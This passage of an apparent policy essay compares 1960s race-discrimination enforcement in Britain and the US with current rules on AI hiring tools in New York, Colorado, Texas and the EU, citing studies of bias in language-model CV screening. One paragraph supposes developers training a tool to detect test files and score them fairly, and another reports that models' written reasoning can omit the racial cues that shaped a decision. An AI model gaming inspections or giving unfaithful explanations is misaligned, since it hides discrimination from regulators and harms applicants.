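That gives employers a reason to keep their tools outside the law, and the definition of a covered tool makes this fairly easy. The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The warehouse employer that rejects 1,900 people on their scores is covered. But suppose a second employer uses the same tool and counts the score for 40 per cent of each applicant's total and years of experience for 45 per cent.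 This employer needs no audit, and its applicants cannot check the weights.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, searched 391 employers' websites for these documents about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

Some of the 95 per cent of employers for which the students found no audit report may not have been breaking the law. They may not have used such tools, or may have decided that their tools were outside the definition. Others may have sent their notices by email or put the report where the students could not find it. The study's term for this is "null compliance", which means that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The Board's count of complaints had a similar weakness.

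Almost all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been good, but an employer with a poor result could also decide that publishing it was riskier than withholding it. The study put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The published audits are therefore likely to be better than the unpublished ones. PEP's job tests probably had a selection problem too, with firms that were worse than average.

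More audits appeared later. Marissa Kumar Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 that employers and employment agencies had published by early November 2024, and described how hard it was to find them and extract their figures. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), an online tracker had found reports from 25 companies by September 2024, but two of those companies had since removed theirs.

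### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, waited for complaints much as the Board had, and by September 2024 it had received none. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that this was because job seekers were "none the wiser". They got a rejection or heard nothing, and did not know why.

In June 2025 Mayuga, who then ran the department, told the City Council that the department still had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga said the department was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the work. The department had taken an "education-first approach", holding round tables and telling community groups and business associations about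 the law.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department received two complaints in that time. Auditors posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool phoned the city's 311 helpline 12 times, and the helpline sent only three of the calls to the right place, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one member of staff told a caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

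The test calls show that the two complaints were not a reliable count even of the people who had tried to complain. If the helpline also lost three quarters of real calls, about eight people might have called. Even eight would be a tiny number in a city of more than eight million, so the helpline's mistakes cannot be the main explanation for so few complaints. Most applicants probably never had anything to report.

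The department found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data used, and the way employers posted the results. The department had reached its decisions without using its formal workbook for such reviews or consulting the city's technology office, although both were available to it.

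Stonham's objection applies in reverse here. PEP tested firms that somebody had accused of discrimination, whereas the department reviewed firms that had come forward with an audit. Its sample of 32 left out companies that had published no audit, which are more likely to be ignoring the law. The 17 possible violations are therefore a poor guide to compliance across the city, which was probably worse.

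Sources disagree about whether the department could investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* reported that the law gave it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors concluded that it could act on its own initiative but rarely did. The department's reply supports the auditors, because it defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources and did not argue that it lacked the power. The department also thought there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any, with only two complaints and a review of 32 volunteers to go on.

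### Changes since the audit

The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, improve training, and track each complaint from arrival to outcome. It also promised to check that employers renewed their audits every year, consult the technology office, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the possible violations the auditors had identified. The reforms therefore mostly help people who already suspect a violation.

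The department has since gained a new commissioner and a much larger budget. In May 2026, Levine told the council that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, its highest number ever (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). The cases Levine described concerned matters such as delivery workers' pay, fast-food workers' schedules and a used-car dealer, and none involved hiring software.

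In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities under Levine and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The department also has a new Research and Analytics Division, which could help with the technical work that Mayuga had said was outside its expertise. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The city now has more capacity to look for violations, but the department has not reversed its refusal to set up a process for finding them without complaints.

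### Matched applications for software

Researchers can now test software the way PEP tested landlords, and far more often. They take a CV, change only the name so that it suggests a different race or sex, and ask the model to assess both versions. The three men PEP sent to the same landlord always differed slightly in other ways.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues randomly assigned names to about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs and had five widely used models score them. The models gave women somewhat higher scores than similar men, and black men lower scores than similar candidates. At a given pass mark, these differences could change a person's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

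An applicant cannot see a gap of that size, and it is almost impossible to find with human testers. Suppose a tool passes 20 per cent of white men and 18 per cent of equally qualified black men. Among 100,000 black applicants, that difference would mean 2,000 extra rejections. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by comparing separate groups of applicants, a researcher would need about 6,000 people in each group. PEP's 60 enquiries were enough only because the landlords' discrimination was so blatant.

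Other experiments found bias in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested commercial and open models on hiring decisions. They added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The models then favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Telling the models not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer solved the problem.

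David Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names to rule out differences between the CVs as the cause. Across 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman about 57 per cent of the time. When Rozado had them score each CV separately, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible. The models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt, an unfairness that no discrimination law covers.

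These results do not fit a simple account in which AI repeats old prejudices, though an earlier experiment fitted it fairly well. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found that three models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of tests. Those models ranked CVs by how closely their text matched a job description, whereas the later experiments mostly used chat models, which developers train further to behave acceptably. That extra training may have reduced some biases and reversed others, but this is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their CVs, names and instructions.

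The disagreement is less of a problem for a legislature than it seems, because a tool that favours black women over equally qualified white men also discriminates, and British and American law protects both groups. The experiments show that the same model can give different results when an employer changes the prompt or has it compare candidates instead of scoring them one at a time. Developers have also released newer models since then. A certificate for a model in general, or for last year's version, would therefore be of little use to the warehouse applicant. The test has to cover the tool as the employer has set it up, and someone has to repeat it after any important change.

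A regulator also cannot rely on a model's explanation of its decision. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer a candidate's race from clues such as the college they had attended, and that this could affect the decision without appearing in the models' written reasoning. A landlord who says that a room has gone may be caught when he offers it to someone else, but a model's plausible explanation that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience is much harder to disprove without running the application again.

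### What matched applications can miss

A matched test mainly detects direct discrimination, because it checks whether the tool treats the same application differently when the signal of race changes. It can miss indirect discrimination. If the warehouse tool deleted every name before scoring, ten thousand pairs of CVs that differed only in the name would get identical scores, and the tool would appear fair. It could still pass 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of black ones because it deducts points for certain postcodes.

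A bias audit would find that gap because it uses real applicants' results. It would not explain the gap, which might come from the postcodes or from a difference in forklift licences that the employer could justify. The two methods work better together, because an investigator can follow the audit by changing one feature at a time to find the cause. If changing only the postcode moves an applicant from 61 to 72, the employer knows what it has to justify.

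Local Law 144 requires the first method but not the second. Its audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability. An applicant such as Derek Mobley, whose remaining claims against Workday include age discrimination, could not learn from a New York audit whether a hiring tool discriminates by age.

### Access to the tool

PEP's testers could knock on a door and ask about a room without the landlord's permission, and he could not tell them from ordinary applicants. Researchers can test language models in a similar way, because anyone can pay to use them. But most have tested the underlying models rather than the products that employers buy, which add their own instructions, job descriptions and pass marks.

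An outsider could test a real product by sending pairs of invented applications through an employer's website. One or two pairs might get through, but thousands would probably break the site's terms of use and waste the employer's time, and its security software might block them. The tester would also see only acceptances and rejections, not whether the software or a member of staff had made the decision. Going to court may not help either, as Mobley found when Workday kept its own bias tests privileged.

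Automation therefore makes discrimination easier to detect for anyone with access to the tool, and harder for everyone else. The gap was smaller in 1967, when a landlord could not have measured his own prejudice with 10,000 enquiries, but an outsider with two friends could discover it in an afternoon. Today a developer can run 10,000 enquiries in a morning, while the people it rejects have no way to run even one.

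The EU AI Act partly addresses this problem. Once its high-risk rules apply, a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can ask for a developer's documents. If the documents do not show whether the system has broken discrimination law, the body can ask the market regulator to organise a technical test. Such a test is stronger than the demonstrations New York City has promised to seek, because an employer demonstrating its own tool may choose which job applications to show.

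A drafter could also require deployers to keep a working copy of each version of the tool, with its settings, for as long as applicants can sue. The regulator could then take 1,000 stored applications, change the names or postcodes, and score them again. It would not have to invent applicants, and it would be testing the tool on the kind of people who actually apply. Because the applications contain personal information, the regulator should do the work on the employer's premises or on a secure system, and not keep the files.

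The regulator can run the test by rerunning stored files, which takes little of anybody's time and does not require seeing the developer's code. Businesses will object that this is a search without suspicion. Their objection would be strong if every test required weeks of interviews, as a factory investigation did in the 1960s. Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what the regulator publishes than to prevent the test.

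Developers might also train a tool to recognise test files and score them fairly. Volkswagen similarly fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions when it detected an official test. Testing with real stored applications makes this harder, because they look like the tool's ordinary work. The regulator can also compare the test scores with those the employer originally recorded. If the tool gives an unchanged application 61 in March and 74 during the inspection, somebody has altered the tool or its settings.

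The regulator should start by testing the tools that people have complained about and a random sample of the rest, including tools whose users claim to be outside the law. It would not need to test every tool. If one tool in 20 had a serious fault, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty tool. To draw that sample, the regulator needs a list of the tools in use, which New York City does not have. The regulator would have such a list if developers had to register each hiring tool and name the employers using it.

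## Settling cases by conciliation or a period to cure

A regulator that finds discrimination can go straight to court or first give the offender a chance to put things right. Under the 1965 Act, no case about a pub or hotel could reach a court until a local committee had tried conciliation. Colorado and Texas instead give a business accused of violating their AI laws a cure period, a fixed time to correct the violation and avoid a penalty.

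### From complaint to assurance

People complained to the Board or directly to a committee, usually in writing, and the Board passed the complaints it received on to the committees. After the conciliation officer's interviews, the two committee members who reviewed the complaint told the landlord whether they had found a case to answer. If they had not, the matter ended. Otherwise, the committee had to use its "best endeavours" to secure a settlement and a satisfactory assurance about the future, as Lord Wade explained in Hansard.

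The landlord therefore knew before the talks began that the committee took the complaint seriously. He could still refuse to take part, because the committee had no power to make him attend.

According to Hansard (1967), only three conciliation officers served all seven committees in May 1967. Jenkins, the Home Secretary, expected to appoint three more soon and agreed with the Board that its staff was adequate for the time being. It probably was, because the 89 complaints within the Act's scope came to about 30 per officer.

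The complainant received no money, only the landlord's assurance that he would not discriminate again. The complainant could not enforce the assurance himself, but he could test it by going back for a drink. If the landlord again refused to serve him, the refusal would help to prove that the discrimination was likely to continue.

### Fifty-four complaints about pubs

Stonham told the Lords that the committees had settled all 54 complaints about pubs locally, without needing to refer any to the Board, but had upheld fewer than half. In at least 28 cases, then, the committee did not find discrimination for the landlord to put right, so at most 26 complaints can be evidence that conciliation worked. Stonham was also counting the assurances that landlords had given, not how many they had kept.

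A pub landlord gave up very little by agreeing to settle. He had to serve paying customers, but he owed no compensation and avoided a court case. If he refused, objectors could also raise his conduct when he next applied for his licence, as Jeremy Thorpe had done with other publicans.

Complaints about jobs were harder to resolve. *An Approach to Race Relations and the Law in Britain* (Bryant, 1970) reports on 366 employment complaints from the first six months of the 1968 Act. By July 1969 the Board had upheld 18 of them and was still considering 189. It had rejected the other 159 as unfounded or outside the law, so it had upheld about one in ten of the complaints it had decided. Some of the rejected complaints may have been mistaken, but an employer's reasons were also much harder to establish than a publican's.

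### The threat behind the talks

The Board thought the pub settlements had depended on the Act's sanctions as well as on goodwill. James Callaghan, Jenkins's successor as Home Secretary, quoted its first report when he introduced the 1968 Bill. According to Hansard, the Board was satisfied that conciliation would have been "virtually impossible" without those sanctions.

Campaigners thought the Act had almost no sanctions. Vishnu Sharma, an organiser for the Indian Workers' Association, called it "toothless", and the writer A. Sivanandan said it was gumless as well, as Bourne recounts. Peplow (2016) argues in *The ‘Linchpin for Success’* that the slow creation of the Board did more damage than historians have recognised, because it showed that neither main party wanted to deal with the issue.

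Both views could be right. A publican who heard from a committee in 1966 knew that the Attorney General could take him to court. The Attorney General later declined to act on the first two cases the Board sent him (Hansard, 1967), but most of the pub settlements date from before that decision, when the threat was still untested. These settlements are poor evidence that landlords would have kept settling once they knew how rarely the threat was carried out.

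The Board's later statements suggest it saw the danger. In September 1968 its journal, as quoted by Bryant, called "simple, speedy and credible enforcement procedures" the prerequisite of successful conciliation. The 1968 Act kept conciliation as the first step but let the Board itself go to court and seek damages for the complainant. Callaghan refused to let the Board summon witnesses or demand documents because he thought such powers were inconsistent with its role as conciliator.

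The National Archives describes a case in which conciliation failed under the new Act. In September 1973 staff at the Mecca Palais, a dance hall in Leicester, turned away Lorne Horsford, who was black, but let his white girlfriend in. The conciliation committee told Mecca that it appeared to have broken the law. Horsford decided that £5 would not cover his embarrassment and asked for £20, partly because he hoped Mecca would refuse and have to fight the case in public. Mecca refused, and offered to invite the couple to a dance as its guests. In November 1975 a judge awarded Horsford £40.

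Horsford wanted other people to hear what Mecca had done, which a quiet settlement could not achieve, though the offer of a free evening might have ended a private quarrel.

Figures from the same archive suggest that a credible threat of court action led businesses to settle. Under the 1968 Act, the Board decided to pursue court action against 101 businesses and individuals after conciliation had failed. When officials counted, 31 cases were still in progress. Of the other 70, 22 had settled out of court, 33 had gone to a hearing, and the Board had withdrawn or ended 15. Nearly a third of the finished cases ended in the kind of agreement that the committees had been unable to get.

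### The American commission that could not sue

Britain had copied conciliation partly from North America, and Mark Bonham Carter, the Board's chairman, travelled to the United States to learn how well it worked, according to the history website South Asian Britain. The EEOC, the federal agency for job discrimination, had opened in July 1965, only months before his Board. It could investigate complaints and seek a settlement, but not sue. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which studied the EEOC's early years, quoted an expert who called the agency "a poor, enfeebled thing" with "the power to conciliate but not to compel".

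EEOC conciliation did not depend on goodwill alone. Workers could sue their employers if conciliation failed, and the Justice Department could sue over a pattern of discrimination. Conciliators made use of this by telling the employer that a signed agreement would end the complainant's right to sue and would include a clause in which the company admitted no violation.

The agreements could be very specific. One company promised that by a set date in July 1966 it would take down the wall dividing its cafeteria, and attached a sketch of the new layout. Another offered a woman immediate work operating a bobbin-cleaning machine. A man who had already found work elsewhere accepted $400 instead of the job he had been refused.

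The EEOC's most ambitious early agreement was with Newport News Shipbuilding in March 1966. It began with 41 complaints and, according to the EEOC, covered about 5,000 black workers, 3,200 of whom were to be promoted. But the company built submarines and aircraft carriers under government contracts worth billions of dollars, and an executive order banned contractors from discriminating. The Labor and Defense Departments were also involved in the case. The EEOC's best settlement was therefore backed by a powerful sanction, the possible loss of those contracts, but that sanction belonged to other parts of the government.

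Most complainants waited a long time and got much less. The EEOC, with a staff of roughly 100, had expected about 2,000 complaints in its first year and received 8,852. The law gave it 60 days to obtain voluntary compliance, but by 1968 it took an average of 16 months to deal with a complaint. Until early 1967, six people in Washington handled every conciliation in the country.

By February 1968 the EEOC had completed 286 successful conciliations and, by its own count, had directly helped 826 people. It estimated that more than 20,000 others had gained jobs or promotions as a result, a figure the Commission on Civil Rights considered a rough guess. *Making Rights Work* (2015) reports that by mid-1969 the EEOC had received over 54,000 claims and finished investigating fewer than half. It had tried to conciliate 1,350 and failed in 729, or 54 per cent. The two sources evidently count cases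 differently, but in both, settlements are a tiny fraction of complaints.

The EEOC told the Senate in 1967 that it would reach more agreements if it had enforcement powers, and the Board made the same argument. Congress came to agree after hearings in 1971. A Senate report found that discrimination was more widespread than Congress had assumed in 1964, and by then many in Congress thought the EEOC presented "largely an ineffectual threat" to employers, according to the EEOC's own history.

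Liberal senators wanted the EEOC to issue its own orders to stop discrimination, while southern opponents wanted it to have no enforcement power. The result let the EEOC sue if conciliation failed, which a press report, *Court Views Equal Opportunity Act Broadly*, called a middle ground. The Senate adopted an amendment along these lines by 45 votes to 39 in February 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress*.

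A sanction adds little to conciliation if the agency has no time to use it, and the EEOC was still slow after it gained the right to sue. EEOC's *The 1970s* records 94,700 unresolved complaints by 1977. The agency's workload had grown with its powers, so the backlog does not show that the right to sue was useless. But GAO's *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Has Made Limited Progress* (1976), a report by Congress's auditors, found that complainants waited about two years on average, that the EEOC made limited use of its right to sue, and that its rate of successful settlements was below the minimum Congress had set.

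### Cure periods in Colorado and Texas

Under Colorado's 2026 law, the Attorney General must notify a developer or deployer of an alleged violation and allow 60 days to cure it, as the law blog Byte Back (2026) explains. The business gets no cure period if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, or if the Attorney General decides that a cure is not possible.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act also allows 60 days to cure a violation. The business must correct the violation, send the Attorney General a written statement that it has done so, with documents showing how, and change its internal policies to prevent a repeat. The cure period applies even to knowing violations. That is odd in a law that bans only intentional discrimination, because a company that deliberately filtered out black applicants could avoid a penalty by stopping within 60 days of being caught.

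In both states, only the official and the business take part in the process. Cases under the 1965 Act and at the early EEOC usually started with a person who had been refused something, and were settled with that person.

| | 1965 Act | EEOC, 1965–72 | Colorado, 2026 | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who deals with the business | Conciliation committee | EEOC conciliator | Attorney General | Attorney General |
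| Part played by the person affected | Complains and is a party to the settlement | Usually complains, and gives up the right to sue if there is a settlement | None required | None required |
| What ends the case | An assurance | A signed agreement | A cure within 60 days | A cure within 60 days and a written statement |
| If that fails | The Board may refer the case to the Attorney General | The complainant may sue | The Attorney General may sue | The Attorney General may sue |

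The 60 days in Colorado and Texas also protect the business from the agency, whereas the limit in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 restricted how long a complainant had to wait for the EEOC. Neither state's law sets a deadline for the Attorney General to notice the violation.

Colorado's exceptions are sensible for a landlord but hard to apply to software. Scoring 2,000 applicants by the same unlawful rule arguably breaks the law 2,000 times. If that counts as "repeatedly", almost no screening tool could qualify for the cure period, but if it does not, a developer could wrong 2,000 people and still count as a first offender. A drafter can avoid the problem by defining a repeated violation as one that continues or recurs after an earlier notice.

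The exception for knowing violations gives developers a reason not to test, as does Britain's rule on knowingly helping someone to discriminate. The statute could encourage testing instead by offering the cure period only to businesses that had tested the tool before they received the notice.

### One tool under both systems

The warehouse tool in the earlier example passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 black applicants. Without the postcodes, which the employer cannot justify using, it would pass 52 and 48.

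Under conciliation, the case starts with the black applicant who scored 61. We assume that the committee has power over jobs, which the 1965 Act did not give it, and can obtain the scores. The officer interviews the applicant and the employer, and two members find a case to answer. The employer settles by giving the applicant an interview and promising to stop using postcodes.

The employer might prefer to give the applicant the interview and leave the tool unchanged. In the 1960s, the EEOC did not let its investigators settle cases on the spot, partly for fear that employers would "buy off" the complainant and keep the practice, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reports. But one investigator complained that the rule kept him from simply telling a willing employer to knock down the wall between two washrooms. A committee dealing with software should have the power to approve a quick remedy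 for the applicant, but should not close the case until the developer has corrected the tool.

Under a cure period, the Attorney General writes to the developer and the employer. The developer removes the postcodes, submits its documents before the sixtieth day, and hears nothing further. Later applicants benefit, probably much sooner than they would under conciliation, but the applicant who scored 61 may never learn that there was a violation.

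In Colorado he would have a separate right to ask for a human to review his rejection, and the employer would have to tell him about that right within 30 days of the decision. But a reviewer who looked only at his application could not see the gap between the groups, and the Attorney General might not discover it until a year after the applicant had given up.

It is also unclear whether Colorado's cure would have to close the gap. The 2026 law dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so the violation might be only a missing notice. The employer could then cure it by sending the notice, and the tool could go on passing 60 and 40. According to Byte Back, the law also prohibits decisions that violate anti-discrimination laws. If so, the employer would have to deal with the gap too. The applicant could still bring a claim under the older laws. In Texas the gap would not by itself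 be a violation, so the Attorney General would have nothing to ask the business to cure.

### What the assurance would have to contain

A publican could promise to serve everyone, and any customer would know by the end of the evening whether he had kept his word. A developer's promise to retrain its tool is worth much less. If it trains the new version on the same hiring records, the tool may pick up race from applicants' schools instead of their postcodes. The assurance should therefore commit the business to a result. For the warehouse tool, it might require the following:

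- The developer removes the postcodes by a stated date, gives the corrected version a new number and supplies it to every employer that uses the tool.
- A tester runs the stored applications through both versions at the employer's own pass mark, and tests new applicants' results after six and twelve months.
- The employer contacts everyone, of any race, whom the old version rejected and the new one passes.
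- If an unjustified gap returns, the employer stops rejecting people on their scores until the developer has corrected it.

The tester would need about 1,200 applicants in each group to measure the gap to within four percentage points, so the developer would usually have to combine results from several employers.

Reopening past rejections is the step a cure period is most likely to omit. In the example, the corrected tool passes eight more black applicants than the old one, so at least eight of those the old tool rejected deserve reconsideration. The employer can find them in minutes if it has kept the applications. Deciding what to offer them is harder, because somebody else now has the job. The early EEOC agreements suggest offering the next suitable vacancy, or money for people who no longer want the job.

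A statute that leaves this out should not treat the violation as fully cured. Suppose a tool that wrongly rejects 3,000 people a year has been in use for two years when the notice arrives, and the developer corrects it on the last day of the cure period. By then the tool has wrongly rejected about 6,500 people, and the correction helps only later applicants.

### Who checks

GAO found that the EEOC did too little to monitor whether employers kept their agreements. It also thought the EEOC should be judged by whether minorities and women had better jobs, because a company can change its procedures without changing whom it hires. The EEOC replied that this ignored its substantial effect on employment practices. Collecting figures on results from thousands of employers was expensive in the 1970s, but a screening tool produces them as it runs, so a regulator now has less excuse for accepting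 a change of procedure as proof.

Colorado requires businesses to keep version numbers, change logs and documents about important corrections for at least three years. These records can prove that a developer changed its tool, but not that the change worked. In Texas the business itself supplies the evidence that it has cured the violation, and neither state's law requires an outside test.

The regulator should choose the tester and the business should pay. If the business chose, testers would have a reason to please their future customers. The regulator should also publish the assurance and the test results, with applicants' names removed. Other people the tool rejected might then find out, which is what Horsford wanted from his case against Mecca.

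### When settlement is the better course

Horsford waited more than two years for his £40, and the case took up the time of a committee, the Board, a judge and a company that could have settled for £20. An applicant who needs work may gain more from an interview next month than from damages in two years.

Lord Wade told the Lords that taking people to court at every sign of discrimination would turn the public against the law rather than against discrimination. Oscar Hahn, who ran a Birmingham factory and chaired the Midlands conciliation committee, thought the law's main purpose was to gain the support of people of goodwill, and that converting the segregationists could come later.

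This argument is stronger for software in one respect. A landlord who disliked black customers had to act against his own wishes to keep his assurance, whereas many developers with a biased tool never wanted it to be biased, and correcting it may take them a few days' work. They have more to fear from admitting the fault, because rejected applicants could use the admission in court. The EEOC's clause denying any violation addressed that fear, and an AI law could copy it. But only people who receive something from the settlement should give up their right to sue.

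The pub settlements depended on conditions that cases about AI tools don't automatically meet. There were few cases, the remedy cost landlords little, and the complainant could check it. Landlords also believed they might end up in court if they refused to settle. A regulator can check an AI tool by testing it, but the threat of court is credible only if the regulator has the staff and the will to sue. If a business breaks its assurance, the regulator should be able to go to court at once, without offering another 60 days to fix the problem.

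## Choosing the sanction and who may go to court

The court order that backed up the conciliation talks was a late addition to the 1965 Bill. Under the version Soskice introduced in May, a publican who discriminated would have faced a fine of £50 or £100, and no committee would have approached him first. By July the Bill no longer made discrimination a crime, and the most a court could do at first was order the publican to stop.

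### Why the government dropped the fines

Under the May version of the bill, the police would have investigated complaints and the Director of Public Prosecutions, a senior official, would have decided whether to charge anyone. According to Hansard, Soskice opposed letting victims prosecute because he wanted the same approach throughout the country and somebody to weed out "frivolous or provocative proceedings". He also thought a public prosecutor should bring the cases because discrimination offended against public policy.

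The criminal standard of proof would have made convictions difficult. The prosecution would have had to prove the publican's real motive, and Soskice accepted that any reasonable doubt about it meant an acquittal. A publican could say that the customer had seemed drunk, and a magistrate who thought this was probably a lie would still have had to acquit him. In a civil case, a judge only has to decide which explanation is more likely.

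Peter Thorneycroft, for the Conservatives, told the Commons that some American states had tried criminal penalties and others conciliation, and that the criminal approach had worked "practically not at all". He said that people were reluctant to bring a prosecution and that a trial gave the accused a platform for his opinions. He named no states and gave no figures. Geoffrey Bindman, the Board's legal adviser, later gave the same reason for the choice of civil sanctions, according to New Law Journal's *A race relations half-century* (2015). These accounts are good evidence of what people believed in 1965, but they don't show that those beliefs about the American states were correct.

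Shirley Williams, a Labour MP, pointed out that in New York a court could back up conciliation with an injunction and substantial penalties for disobeying it. Thorneycroft replied that he would look sympathetically at enforcement through the civil courts if the government dropped the criminal penalties.

A group of Labour lawyers led by Anthony Lester had also called for civil law, modelled on American and Canadian law, and the Campaign Against Racial Discrimination took up the idea, as Bourne recounts. These campaigners wanted the law to cover discrimination in every field. The government adopted the civil form that both sides preferred but kept its own short list of places where the law would apply.

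The change did less to calm the licensed trade. According to Hansard, Richard Sharples told the Commons in July that criminal sanctions would have made a licensee's position "impossible", but that the trade still had doubts. Many publicans were managers employed by large brewers, and a brewer might move a manager who kept attracting complaints, even if none succeeded. One MP feared that a publican who told a conciliation officer why he had refused a customer might be sued for slander. Peter Griffiths, the Conservative MP for Smethwick, called the Bill an "agitators' charter" because campaigners had announced that they would test it within 24 hours of it becoming law. Most of these fears were about complaints, which the civil version made easier to bring.

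Supporters of the change also worried about a backlash. In the Lords, Wade doubted that prosecutions could do much about the causes of racial conflict. The Bishop of Coventry liked the Attorney General's control over proceedings because it took the facts away from "the emotional temper of a local situation" (Hansard).

One Conservative told the Commons in July that the publicans had exchanged a small penalty for a much larger one. A man who is fined pays and is done, he said, whereas an injunction is perpetual, and anyone who breaks it can be imprisoned indefinitely for contempt. He was right about injunctions, but the Bill's test made it very unlikely that a court would grant one against a publican.

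### A course of conduct that was likely to continue

A judge had to find that the defendant had engaged in a course of conduct and was likely to persist unless the court restrained him. The Bill did not specify how many refusals made a course of conduct. The same Conservative pointed out that courts had taken "persistent cruelty" in marriage cases to mean two incidents, and he expected them to require at least two here. Soskice said that one act was "nothing like enough", although a single act might be so outrageous that a court could infer a pattern from it. A notice in the window saying "No coloureds wanted" would be the strongest evidence that a refusal was part of a pattern.

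The refusals could involve different people. Soskice described a cinema that turned away one black customer, another three days later, and so on for three months. These customers did not have to know about each other or allege a pattern, because the conciliation committee would put their complaints together. This was sensible, but it relied on people complaining. If only one rejected customer in ten complained, the cinema would typically turn away about 20 people before the committee had two complaints.

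The committee's papers were of limited use in court because nobody could give evidence of what a person had told the committee unless that person consented. A publican who admitted to the conciliation officer that he operated a colour bar could refuse to let the admission be used in court, and the Attorney General would then need to prove the colour bar some other way.

MPs also discussed how far back the court should look. A Conservative proposed a three-year limit. Soskice preferred to leave this to the Attorney General's discretion, because a course of conduct could last a long time.

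The need to show that the conduct would continue made sense for an order about the future, but it left past discrimination without a remedy. A publican who had turned away black customers for years could start serving them when the committee wrote to him. If the judge believed he had changed, there were no grounds for an order, and the customers he had already refused got nothing.

### Three referrals and no injunction

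One of the first two cases that the Board sent to the Attorney General concerned the Albert Hotel in Great Yarmouth. Hugh Gray, a Labour MP, said the proprietor had turned out a man and his wife "simply because the man was coloured", after they had occupied their room (Hansard (1967)). The Board reported the case on 31 October 1966, and the Attorney General told Gray this two days later (Hansard (1966)).

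According to Hansard, the Attorney General announced on 27 February 1967, almost four months after the report, that he would not sue in either case. He said that, on the evidence he had, the Albert did not appear to be a hotel within the meaning of the Act, and that the evidence in the other case did not establish a course of conduct.

He did not explain why the Albert Hotel would not count as a hotel under the Act. The most likely reason is that the Act borrowed its definition from the law on innkeepers, which covered only places that took any suitable traveller "without special contract". A seaside hotel whose guests booked their holidays in advance might well fall outside that definition. The Albert Hotel case seems to be the flagrant one Lord Wade mentioned to the Lords in June 1967.

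A third case was still under consideration at that time, according to Wade in Hansard, and the total had reached four by 1968. *60 years on* (Jeraj, 2025) reports that none of the four reached the county court, which would mean that no judge ever granted an injunction under the Act's discrimination clause. The Attorney General's answer confirms this for the first two cases, but for the other two the claim rests on Jeraj's article, written almost 60 years later.

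| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints to the Board by 31 March 1967 | 327 |
| Complaints within the Act's scope | 89 |
| Cases sent to the Attorney General by June 1967 | 3 |
| Injunctions | 0 |

Discrimination was not a crime under the Act as passed, though some accounts of the Act mention convictions. Law Gazette, for example, describes a 17-year-old found guilty "of racial discrimination" in October 1967. The charge was presumably stirring up racial hatred.

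Wade took the small number of referrals as a sign that conciliation was working. It probably was working in pubs, but the Attorney General's two refusals to sue suggest that the Act's own requirements also help explain the absence of injunctions. One case failed on the definition of a place and the other on the requirement of a course of conduct. He did not say in either case that proceedings would be against the public interest. The Board or the victims would have met the same two obstacles if they had been able to sue.

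Even so, a right to sue would have helped the couple in Great Yarmouth. Only the Attorney General could sue, so his opinion about the word "hotel" settled the matter. If the couple could have sued, a judge would have had to decide what the word meant, and might have disagreed with him. If the judge had agreed, the Board would have had a court's ruling to show Parliament when it asked for a wider Act.

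### Damages in 1968 and direct access in 1976

The *Race Relations Act 1968* took the power to bring civil proceedings over discrimination from the Attorney General and gave it to the Race Relations Board alone, so victims still couldn't sue. The Board could seek an injunction, damages, or both.

Damages made it possible to deal with a single refusal. Hansard records Callaghan telling the Commons that they were an appropriate remedy where one act had caused somebody a material loss. They covered expenses and "loss of opportunity", meaning the loss of a benefit the person might have expected. Callaghan did not expect the sums to be large. Selected county courts heard the cases, and the judge sat with two assessors who had special knowledge of race relations.

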